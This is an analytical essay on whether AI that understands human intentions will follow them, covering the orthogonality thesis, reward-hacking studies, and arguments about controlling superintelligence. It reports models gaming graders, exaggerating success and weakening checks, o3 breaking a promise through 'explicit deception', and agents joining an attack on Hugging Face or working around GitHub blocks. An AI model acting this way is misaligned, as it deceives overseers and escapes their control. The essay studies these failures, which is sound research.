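His argument works for mistakes about facts. If the engineers said that the drug doesn't produce pleasure, an intelligent machine would check. But if they said that they never wanted anyone on a drip, the machine could fully accept this and continue, because the drip could still produce the most pleasure. Continuing would be inconsistent only if the machine's goal were to do what the engineers wanted, and in Marcus's example its goal is to maximize pleasure.

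Loosemore makes a better point when he suggests that engineers could add code to compare the machine's plans with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore found the warning odd, since the machine was supposed to consult the programmers before it acted.

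They seem to have had different instructions in mind. Rewiring people's brains is a very effective way for a machine to get as much approval as possible, but it breaks the rule if the machine must get its programmers' approval before doing anything. Requiring approval first is clearly safer, but someone still has to define the rule. Even an honest explanation changes the listener's brain a little, so the definition would need to specify which changes are forbidden.

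### How a machine can know and not care

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) answers the objection he had earlier left open. He lists it among the arguments of people who doubt that AI is dangerous, under the heading "If AI is as Capable as You Say, it Will not Make Dumb Mistakes". He agrees that it "seems like a paradox", but replies that an AI system could be very good at achieving goals without sharing humanity's. In this reply the machine is no longer "dumb", since it understands people but has different goals.

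The standard theory of rational choice shows how this is possible. An agent compares its options by their expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action. U(o) is the utility, or score, the agent gives the outcome. The sum covers all possible outcomes, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. Intelligence makes the probability estimates more accurate and improves the search for good actions. U defines the agent's goal, and a better understanding of the world doesn't have to change it.

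Suppose U measures only pleasure, on a scale from 0 to 100. The drip scores 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the machine gives it a 90 per cent chance of success, so its expected utility is 90. Better health and friendships would score 70, with a 95 per cent chance of success, for an expected utility of 66.5, so the machine chooses the drip.

Now the machine learns that people would hate the drip and try to stop it. This lowers the drip's chance of success to 70 per cent and its expected utility to 70, which is still higher than that of health and friendships. If the chance fell to 60 per cent, the machine would choose health and friendships instead. It would have understood the order all along and switched only because the drip had become less likely to succeed, so it would go back to the drip if people became less able to resist. A machine's good behaviour while people can still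 stop it therefore doesn't show that it has the goal they intended.

Engineers could avoid this by making U measure how well an outcome matches what people meant. As the machine's understanding improved, it would then follow their intentions more closely. But engineers have to set this goal before the machine becomes superintelligent, when neither they nor the machine may be able to define "what people meant" precisely enough. They can't rely on the superintelligence to supply the definition later, because by then it already has a goal. It might be able to work out exactly what they should have written but have no reason to rewrite itself.

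The formula separates knowledge from goals more neatly than a real machine might. If a machine learned its goals and its understanding of language together, the two could share concepts, and improving one might improve the other. People can look for evidence of this in existing AI models, some of which can explain an instruction correctly and still break it.

### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Nick Bostrom named the general claim the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal is only a step towards something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and goals were the two axes of a graph, an agent could in principle be at almost any point on it. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting grains of sand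 and making as many paperclips as possible.

In ordinary chess, for example, a player tries to trap the opponent's king, while in suicide chess a player tries to lose all their own pieces. Searching ahead for good moves is useful in both games, but being good at it doesn't determine which game a program should try to win.

The orthogonality thesis removes the contradiction in Yampolskiy's paradox because it allows a superintelligence to know what people meant and pursue something else, but it doesn't show that this is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by moving from this possibility to a much stronger claim about how AI will turn out. Bostrom's original arguments support the possibility. For example, he pointed out that an artificial mind could lack any concern for loyalty or reputation,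 which members of a social species often care about.

Commercial pressure is one reason to expect machines to have more convenient goals. Yampolskiy cites Alexander Kruel's argument that AI systems are products of research and development, not random picks from all possible minds. To survive testing and competition, each generation has to be better than the last at understanding what people mean and doing it. Yampolskiy answers that better doesn't mean perfect, as the poor quality of most software shows. That is a fair warning, but Kruel still has good reason to think a paperclip maximizer is an unlikely product. The more worrying possibility is a machine that passes every test its makers can think of but fails to do what they wanted in situations they never tested.

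### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller, who edited the volume that contained Yampolskiy's 2012 paper, and Michael Cannon attacked the use of the orthogonality thesis from another direction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
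- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They call the first premise the "singularity claim", where "singularity" means the arrival of superintelligence. They accept both premises, but only because they think "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

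They then try to repair the argument by using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so something far more intelligent than people should be able to do the same. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that this was a strange way to live.

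If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes the problem. Existing programs play chess and Go far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing outside the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to see a wider problem as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

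Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary super-program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual stories, it can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no principled reason why it should have the first kind of thought and not the second, and they connect this with Yampolskiy's paradox.

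They don't conclude that AI is safe, because a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly. They also admit that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument for existential risk.

### Having a thought and acting on it

Müller and Cannon invited criticism in a 2021 LessWrong thread, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* An early commenter replied that their first premise is too strong, because most people who worry about AI think only that a superintelligence *could* escape human control. Müller and Cannon called this an important point and acknowledged that the argument might not need certainty.

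A more damaging reply is that Müller and Cannon misread the orthogonality thesis. They took it to mean that an agent can't consider whether its goals are good, but Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an agent can have, and doesn't limit what it can think about. As one commenter put it, an agent can consider any proposition without being moved by it. Another commenter, who believes in objective moral truths, granted that a paperclip maximizer could discover that making paperclips is wrong, but asked how this knowledge would change its behavior.

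A third commenter invented a story to show what it is like to care about nothing except a game of Go. In the story, kidnappers have locked up everyone on Earth and put you in a lifelike simulation, where the other characters look human but feel nothing. Everyone will go free if White wins a certain game of Go, but will be tortured forever if Black wins. A kind and thoughtful person would bribe the characters, seize power over them and even kill them to make White win. That person could understand every thought on Müller and Cannon's list and would still set most of the ethical ones aside. AlphaGo+++ would act the same way, even without believing the story, if it cared about Go as much as this person cares about the prisoners.

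The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a fuller reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises and can include reflection on goals. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because its goal hasn't changed yet, that standard is the number of paperclips. Keeping the old goal will almost always produce more paperclips, so the machine keeps it.

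Häggström describes one situation in which the paperclip maximizer would change its final goal. A more powerful AI system, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the maximizer and reads its code. The captor offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it can find if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer reflects on its final goal and, using only instrumental reasoning, rewrites it because that leads to more paperclips.

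He also explains why some thoughts might be unavailable to AlphaGo+++. A superintelligence can consider anything people can consider, including the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't accept that claim, because it is false. Likewise, if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, is false for AlphaGo+++, which rejects it because it reasons well.

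This reply supplies the step that Müller and Cannon found missing from the existential-risk argument, but only for machines with a fixed final goal by which they judge everything, including changes to that goal. People don't seem to be like this. Häggström suggests that human flexibility may be a sign of confusion about what we want rather than of superior intelligence. But a machine that learned its goals from human examples might have the same confusion. One LessWrong commenter noted that many arguments about AI risk apply only to agents with an explicit and stable utility function.

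Another commenter proposed AIXI-tl, a mathematically defined agent that would need far too much computing power to run, as proof that a superintelligence can have stable goals. Someone pointed out in reply that AIXI-tl can't reason about its goals at all, so it can't show what would happen to a machine that did. AIXI-tl is still relevant to how an instrumental intelligence could see beyond a game board, because its method isn't limited to one kind of environment.

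Human beings may be better evidence. One commenter listed Adolf Hitler, a Buddhist seeking nirvana and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. All of them had general intelligence and could reflect, yet they pursued very different goals for years. Reflection clearly doesn't lead everyone to the same goals, at least at the human level. Even if it eventually did, a machine absorbed in Go might not think about ethics until millions of years after it had destroyed all life.

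### If there are objective moral truths

Häggström admits that his argument could fail if morality is objective. But a superintelligence would become good simply by being intelligent only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them feels compelled to act on them. Philosophers disagree about all three conditions, and Häggström is sceptical.

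Häggström also accepts that part of his reasoning is circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximizer couldn't recognize a worthier goal and adopt it, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its only goal. This answer assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal such as paperclips, which would be false if moral knowledge always changed a mind's goals.

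Even if all three claims are true, people might not be safe. Müller and Cannon themselves think some arguments support the view that human extinction would be the best outcome. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if the true morality required maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this morality would turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are not very efficient at producing it. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximize pleasure.

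Häggström concludes that the possibility of an objective morality lowers the risk but does not remove it. If someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that all three claims are true, and assumes that they would make a superintelligence harmless, the risk falls by a fifth. Häggström estimated the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the truth might lie between the orthogonality thesis and a single objective morality. A machine that kept revising its goals might settle on any of several final goals, depending on where it started. A LessWrong commenter gave a human example, in which an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist both become more intelligent but neither changes sides, because history, not logic, determined which country each loved. If machines are like this, their makers would need to choose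 a starting goal that leads to a good final one, rather than specify every human value correctly at the start. To do so, they would have to know in advance where each starting goal leads.

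## AI models that understand an instruction and still break it

Anyone can test part of this dispute by asking a language model what an order means and then watching what it does. The first results seemed reassuring because the models had plenty of common sense.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Earlier warnings about AI often described machines that took orders literally. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be further from a building, and a genie throws her out of it. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), preferred a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. In a 2017 talk, Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional picture of AI.

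Unlike the broom, GPT-4 generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said. Barnett (2023) pointed this out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, adding that GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should expect it to be easier to make AI pursue human values than they had thought.

Barnett stressed that he wasn't accusing them of believing that AI would never understand those values. He thought they had expected two separate difficulties, first producing a function that rates how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person could, and then making a machine care about that function. He thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards removing the first difficulty, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good, but he didn't claim that it cared about the answer.

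Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He wrote that getting human values into a machine's preferences is a separate and much harder task than getting them into its predictions. He compared a good understanding of people to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which help a little but don't solve the main problem.

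This partly misses Barnett's point, which was about models that exist well before superintelligence. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early, but he denied that this solved a major part of the problem.

Bensinger also argued that preferences should be harder to get right than beliefs. When a machine has false beliefs, reality "bites back" because its predictions fail. But a machine that doesn't care about people can predict the stars or the economy just as well as one that does. One commenter objected that developers decide which errors are penalised, so if half of the training examples reward considerate behaviour, a model is penalised as much for bad preferences as for false beliefs.

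In reply, Bensinger imagined developers who want a machine to make as many diamonds as possible. Suppose the machine's actual goal is to calculate digits of pi, but it believes that making diamonds will help. It behaves just like a machine whose goal is to make diamonds, so the developers see nothing to correct during training.

Both sides therefore accept that a machine can know what people mean, which largely answers Yampolskiy's fear that it would be too dumb to have common sense. They disagree about how much this knowledge helps. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a machine can understand honesty without being honest, but argues that because current models learn human concepts so early in their development, these concepts are more likely to shape the models' motivations.

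### Cheating after a request not to cheat

Barnett had also said that GPT-4 carried out people's intentions in practice. Later models have often failed to do this when they could get a better score some other way. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose.

METR published a study of this behavior in June 2025. It gave models realistic software engineering problems and tried several ways of asking for an honest solution. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, reproduces the results.

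| Request | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| The original instructions | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the script to fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The rates are all multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests that METR ran only about 20 attempts with each wording. If so, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent is two attempts and could easily be chance. The table therefore doesn't show that any wording reduced cheating, or that asking for the intended methods increased it, but none of the requests came close to stopping it. The model cheated most of the time even with the original instructions, so the figures are also weak evidence of how often models cheat on other work.

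*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller set of tests, adapted one task from METR and some from another group, Palisade. Of the five models tested, OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7.

Newer models still cheat. Rogero cites METR's finding that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one group of tasks. In June the software company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark and judged that in 63 per cent of the successful ones, the model had found a known solution instead of working one out. This makes the benchmark a less reliable test of ability, though an ordinary user may want a programmer to look up a known fix.

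Models also cheat outside tests. The research group Transluce examined records of real programming sessions and found that models often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It rated nearly 2 per cent of the sessions in one collection as severe cases.

### What the models were aiming at

METR's study concentrated on o3 and programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) covers models from several companies in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one setting, the model is a sales agent that can't reach its quota with valid sales but can log invalid ones. In another, it has to summarize an article, but the file is empty, and the scoring program checks only that there is an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the article was missing, read the scoring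 program and made up a summary.

Every leading model they tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. To find out why, they compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The training increased the rate of cheating in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, the rate quadrupled in the coding settings but rose by only 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because developers use so many coding problems in training. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat before this training.

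These results don't show a cheating model's goal. As with Bensinger's diamonds, a model whose goal is to help its users and a model whose goal is a high score behave the same way whenever helping users scores well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what the model believes about the grader, the automated process that scores its work.

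The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of o3 saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although using it was the way to finish the task.

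| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief that honesty scores well. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the model described its plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead.

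Training seems to have made later versions more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than simply better at absorbing invented documents. To test this, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set various authorities against each other. As training went on, the models sided more and more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. Their behaviour changed much less when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leaders.

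### Faulty scores

The late version of o3 fits the description "knows but does not care" better than any of the imaginary machines, because people have watched it break a promise it understood. But reward hacking has more ordinary explanations, such as mistakes in how developers score the work. If a scoring program gives full marks to code that fools its tests, training will strengthen the habit of fooling them.

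A system can fail this way without understanding anything about people or what they want. Rogero gives the example of image classifiers that were supposed to detect pneumonia. They learned to recognize X-rays from hospitals with more pneumonia patients, and did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

For language models, faulty scoring and not caring are compatible explanations, since faulty scoring may produce a model that doesn't care. It matters more whether training has taught the model a few tricks or a general habit of pursuing the score. Højmark and colleagues took two models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests and measured how far each one's coding style shifted towards what it believed the grader preferred. The training had increased the shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Both models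 had therefore learned something more general than a few tricks, though the effect was much smaller in Kimi.

According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

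Developers had more success with a stranger remedy, telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that a model that hacked was following its instructions. This suggests that the wider harm comes less from learning to hack than from learning to disobey. But researchers don't understand well why the remedy works, and it has known gaps.

Other remedies help but don't solve the problem. Developers can catch some cheating by reading the notes that a model writes while it reasons. But if they penalize the model for what the notes contain, it may learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) instead adjusts a model's internal activity when that activity moves strongly in a direction associated with hacking. This reduced hacking in coding tasks, and the same kind of adjustment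 carried over to tasks in ordinary language. A written specification that rules out reward hacking was also effective.

### Unclear orders and weak security

Some apparent disobedience may be misunderstanding. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' coding settings, one test expects a wrong answer, and a model counts as cheating if its code passes every test. A model could reasonably assume that the tests define what the user wants. The researchers admit that some of their settings may be ambiguous, though they note that at least one model rarely cheated in most of them. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72 per cent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

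Unclear instructions explain only part of the cheating, because clearer ones don't always stop it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that naming the exact exploit and forbidding it brought cheating close to zero in the sales setting, but made much less difference in coding. In the setting with the empty file, telling models to skip any task they couldn't do reduced made-up answers to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for every other model. Outside an experiment, developers can't name every exploit in advance. A vague instruction also can't explain the broken promise, because the promise named the forbidden tool.

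Impossible tasks also played a part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the OpenAI agents involved had been given such tasks by mistake, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assignment.

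Weak security is part of the explanation for any break-in, since effective isolation would have prevented it, but it doesn't explain why the agents tried. Better barriers don't remove the cause of the attempts. Rogero reports that when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, the team's agents looked for ways around the block.

Unclear orders are the only one of these explanations that is an alternative to "knows but does not care", and they account for some of the cases but not the clearest ones. Faulty scoring explains where the indifference came from, and weak security explains how much damage it could do.

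### What carries over to a superintelligence

The broken promise is a clear counterexample to the claim that a machine that knows what people mean will always do it. Anyone who defends the claim by objecting that o3 doesn't really "know" anything and only produces the right words would need to explain what kind of knowledge does guarantee obedience and why a superintelligence would have it.

The case doesn't show how often a superintelligence would disobey. It isn't even clear whether cheating becomes more common as models improve. Rogero describes two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, although OpenAI's models were an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other. A third study found that more capable models cheated less.

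Today's models also look less like Bostrom's paperclip maximizer than the phrase "does not care" suggests. The maximizer pursues one goal everywhere. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour according to what it predicted would score well, and its preference for the grader was stronger in some kinds of task than in others. This is better evidence for a future machine that behaves well only while it is rewarded than for a maximizer. Without a grader, pursuing high scores gives such a machine no reason to do what its developers intend.

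This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Someone who tested the late version of o3 only after it had learned that honesty scores well would have seen it keep its promise 91 per cent of the time. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds and found that models can also appear safe because they misunderstand the task. A more capable model might understand the task and stop behaving safely.

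One commenter on Barnett's post accepted that current models care about people's preferences to some extent, but said the hard part had always been making powerful AI care about them robustly. The o3 results support that worry, because more training for high scores made the model's honesty depend more on the grader. However, the results come from versions without safety training, so they don't show how the finished product would behave.

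The same experiment on finished models would be more informative. If they kept the promise whatever they believed about the grader, that would be good evidence that safety training can make a model do what people mean, at least at its present level of ability. If they still followed the grader, safety training would probably have taught them mainly which answers score well. Even this test might fail on a superintelligence, which could recognize the invented documents as a trick. Højmark and colleagues found no clear signs that their models were suspicious in this way, but some models recognized simpler tests, in which the prompt stated the grader's preference, and chose their answers accordingly.

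## Whether a superintelligence that must be controlled can be controlled

When o3 broke its promise, the researchers could still retrain it or switch it off. According to the control dilemma, people need this kind of power over a superintelligence but can't have it, however well it understands their orders.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "control problem". The narrow problem is how people can stay in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. The wide problem is how to make sure the system turns out well by human standards. A superintelligence that ruled the world kindly would solve the wide problem but not the narrow one, which is the problem the dilemma concerns.

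### Good's condition and the doubts about confinement

Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it is odd, because people would be relying on the machine they want to control. If it is docile enough to give honest instructions, they already have some control over it, and if it isn't, the instructions are worthless. A docile machine could still help people keep its successors docile, but something else has to make the first one docile, and Good didn't explain what.

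In 1993, Vinge doubted that either confinement or built-in rules would control a superintelligence. He thought confinement was impractical because the machine might think a million times faster than its guards, and so have about 2,700 years of thought for each of their days. He also thought that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous models.

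Chalmers considered a stricter form of confinement, in which people create AI inside a simulated world with no contact with the real one. The AI would be useless if no information could get out, because nobody could learn anything from it, but even watching it lets information out. Informal confinement experiments, with a person playing the machine, have also been discouraging, because some ended in a release.

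### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy turns these doubts into a general claim that nobody can fully control advanced AI, first in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and then at greater length in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He complains that researchers are trying to solve the control problem without first proving that it has a solution. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, but his claim is about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

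He distinguishes four kinds of control, using a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder of the road |
| Aligned | Drives to the next rest stop, because the passenger probably needs a toilet |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger would benefit from a workout |

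Yampolskiy argues that none of the four types of control guarantees both control and safety. Explicit control is unsafe because people give mistaken, contradictory and malicious orders. Under delegated control, the machine is in charge. He regards the other two as compromises that give up some control and some safety, and concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both".

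The car example doesn't really support this trade-off. Implicit control is much safer for the passenger than explicit control and delays the stop by only a few seconds, and most passengers would prefer it. Aligned control can give the passenger less safety and less control than implicit control. If the passenger has seen smoke coming from the engine, driving on to a rest stop is dangerous and isn't what they asked for. How much people lose depends on how well the machine understands them and whether they can correct it. Yampolskiy's worry is more serious for a superintelligence, because people may not be able to tell when it has misjudged what they want.

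Yampolskiy has two further arguments against delegated control. The first is about Yudkowsky's proposal for Friendly AI, which would do what wiser versions of us would want. Yampolskiy thinks these wiser versions would differ so much from us that carrying out their wishes would amount to replacing us. This is a real danger if the change is sudden, but a faithful version of the proposal should take into account people's wish not to be replaced.

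He also argues that an ideal adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values would not be very useful. This confuses values with knowledge. A doctor can want what the patient wants, a long and healthy life, and be useful because she knows more about how to achieve it.

### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that safe explicit control is impossible. Suppose someone orders the machine to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has still violated an order. He models the argument on the liar paradox, "This sentence is false".

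No machine can obey the order "Disobey this order", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. The argument therefore correctly shows that no machine can obey every order people can put into words. But the same is true of a soldier or a pocket calculator. Because the argument doesn't depend on intelligence, it can't show that a superintelligence is harder to control than either of them.

Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from an impossible order, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because a machine that follows "Disobey!" is forced to disobey. But the machine can respond safely to both orders in the same way, by reporting that it can't carry out the order and waiting for another. Its owners can still switch it off.

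An order about other orders is more dangerous. "Disobey every order after this one" is consistent, and a machine that obeyed it would be out of control from then on. The owners therefore can't have both a machine that obeys every order and a guarantee that they can always stop it. This conflict between control and safety is mild, because the owners can build the machine to refuse any order that would stop them from switching it off. Similarly, many legal systems don't let people sell themselves into slavery.

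Yampolskiy's argument rules out complete explicit control and very little else. It appears in *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of his paper published by Daily Philosophy, and in *Limits to the controllability of AGI*, a summary by von Wendt and Ellen. One commenter on the summary complained that the arguments were mostly about "grossly non-central semantics" and that Yampolskiy had discussed two extremes without supporting the claim that nothing between them can work. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary featured some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

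### Perfect control and permanent safety

One of those results comes from control theory. A regulator that works by correcting errors can never be perfect, because it responds only after an error has occurred. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heat only after the temperature has dropped, which is what it is supposed to prevent. Yet thermostats keep rooms comfortable, so proving that perfect control is impossible doesn't rule out adequate control.

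Yampolskiy answers that only perfect control is adequate when a single failure could wipe out humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument from an interview in which he compared lasting control of a superintelligence to a "perpetual safety machine". He argued that people would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug and keep it that way for a hundred years or more.

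The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but no known law rules out lasting safety. Lasting safety doesn't require zero risk, but the risk has to fall fast enough. If the risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, people have a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century without one. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, they have about a 98 per cent chance of never having one. Nobody knows whether the risk would fall fast enough, and a machine that kept rewriting itself could make it rise.

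### How a harm checker would solve the halting problem

The best-known impossibility proof comes from computer science. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagine a checker called Harm. Given any program and its input, Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program will harm people. A guard with this checker could let every harmless program run and block the rest.

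They show that Harm can't exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single algorithm can do this correctly for every program. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

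The proof about harm has six steps.

1. Suppose that Harm exists.
2. Choose any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. "Yes" means that T stops, and "no" means that it runs forever.
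6. This works for every T and I, so Harm solves the halting problem. Since no algorithm can do that, Harm doesn't exist.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm, because the checker only has to judge it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that is easier to picture. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has not been proved. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4×10^18, so the program would pass any test of practical length.

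Alfonseca and colleagues apply their proof to superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a general-purpose computer can. An ordinary laptop can do this too, apart from its limited memory, so the proof applies equally to laptops. They acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and that no phone app has yet started a nuclear war. Their doubt that people could be equally relaxed about a superintelligence is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

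The claim in their paper's title also depends on how they define containment. A machine is "containable" only if its guards can both stop it when it would do harm and let it run whenever it wouldn't. By this definition, people who lock a machine away and never run it haven't contained it, although it can't hurt anyone. In their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they called containment impossible in principle, but by 2021 they had narrowed the claim to "total containment". The Max Planck Society dropped this qualification in its press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, and reported that controlling a superintelligent AI would be fundamentally impossible.

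### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows that no single algorithm can judge every program correctly, but people may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. A program that prints one word and stops is easy to verify, and engineers have used formal proofs in critical systems such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues don't expect such proofs to work for a superintelligence, because the proofs apply only to very restricted programs and inputs. A machine meant to help with epidemics and poverty would have to take in the state of the world as input.

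A guard can also reject every program that nobody has proved safe. Alfonseca and colleagues say that people will have to accept some errors, however few, when they decide whether a machine is harmful. That is true if the guard must judge every program correctly, but a guard that can reject unproven programs can limit its errors to keeping out harmless ones. According to Pérez-Acle, eBPF already works this way. It lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe.

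This policy always excludes some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one for any reliable set of rules. The program searches for a proof, under those rules, that it is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Reliable rules can't prove the program safe, because it would then perform that action. It therefore never does, so it is safe but unapproved. Nobody loses much by rejecting such a program, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the guard would also have to reject every superintelligence worth having, in which case the policy would amount to a ban.

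A time limit makes the question decidable, because the guard can run the program in isolation for the whole period. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent performed the forbidden action. An eight-step test wrongly passed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, while a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. So difficult cases are rare among random programs. But a superintelligence trying to fool its guards wouldn't write random programs, and it might cause harm without taking any single step that a test could look for.

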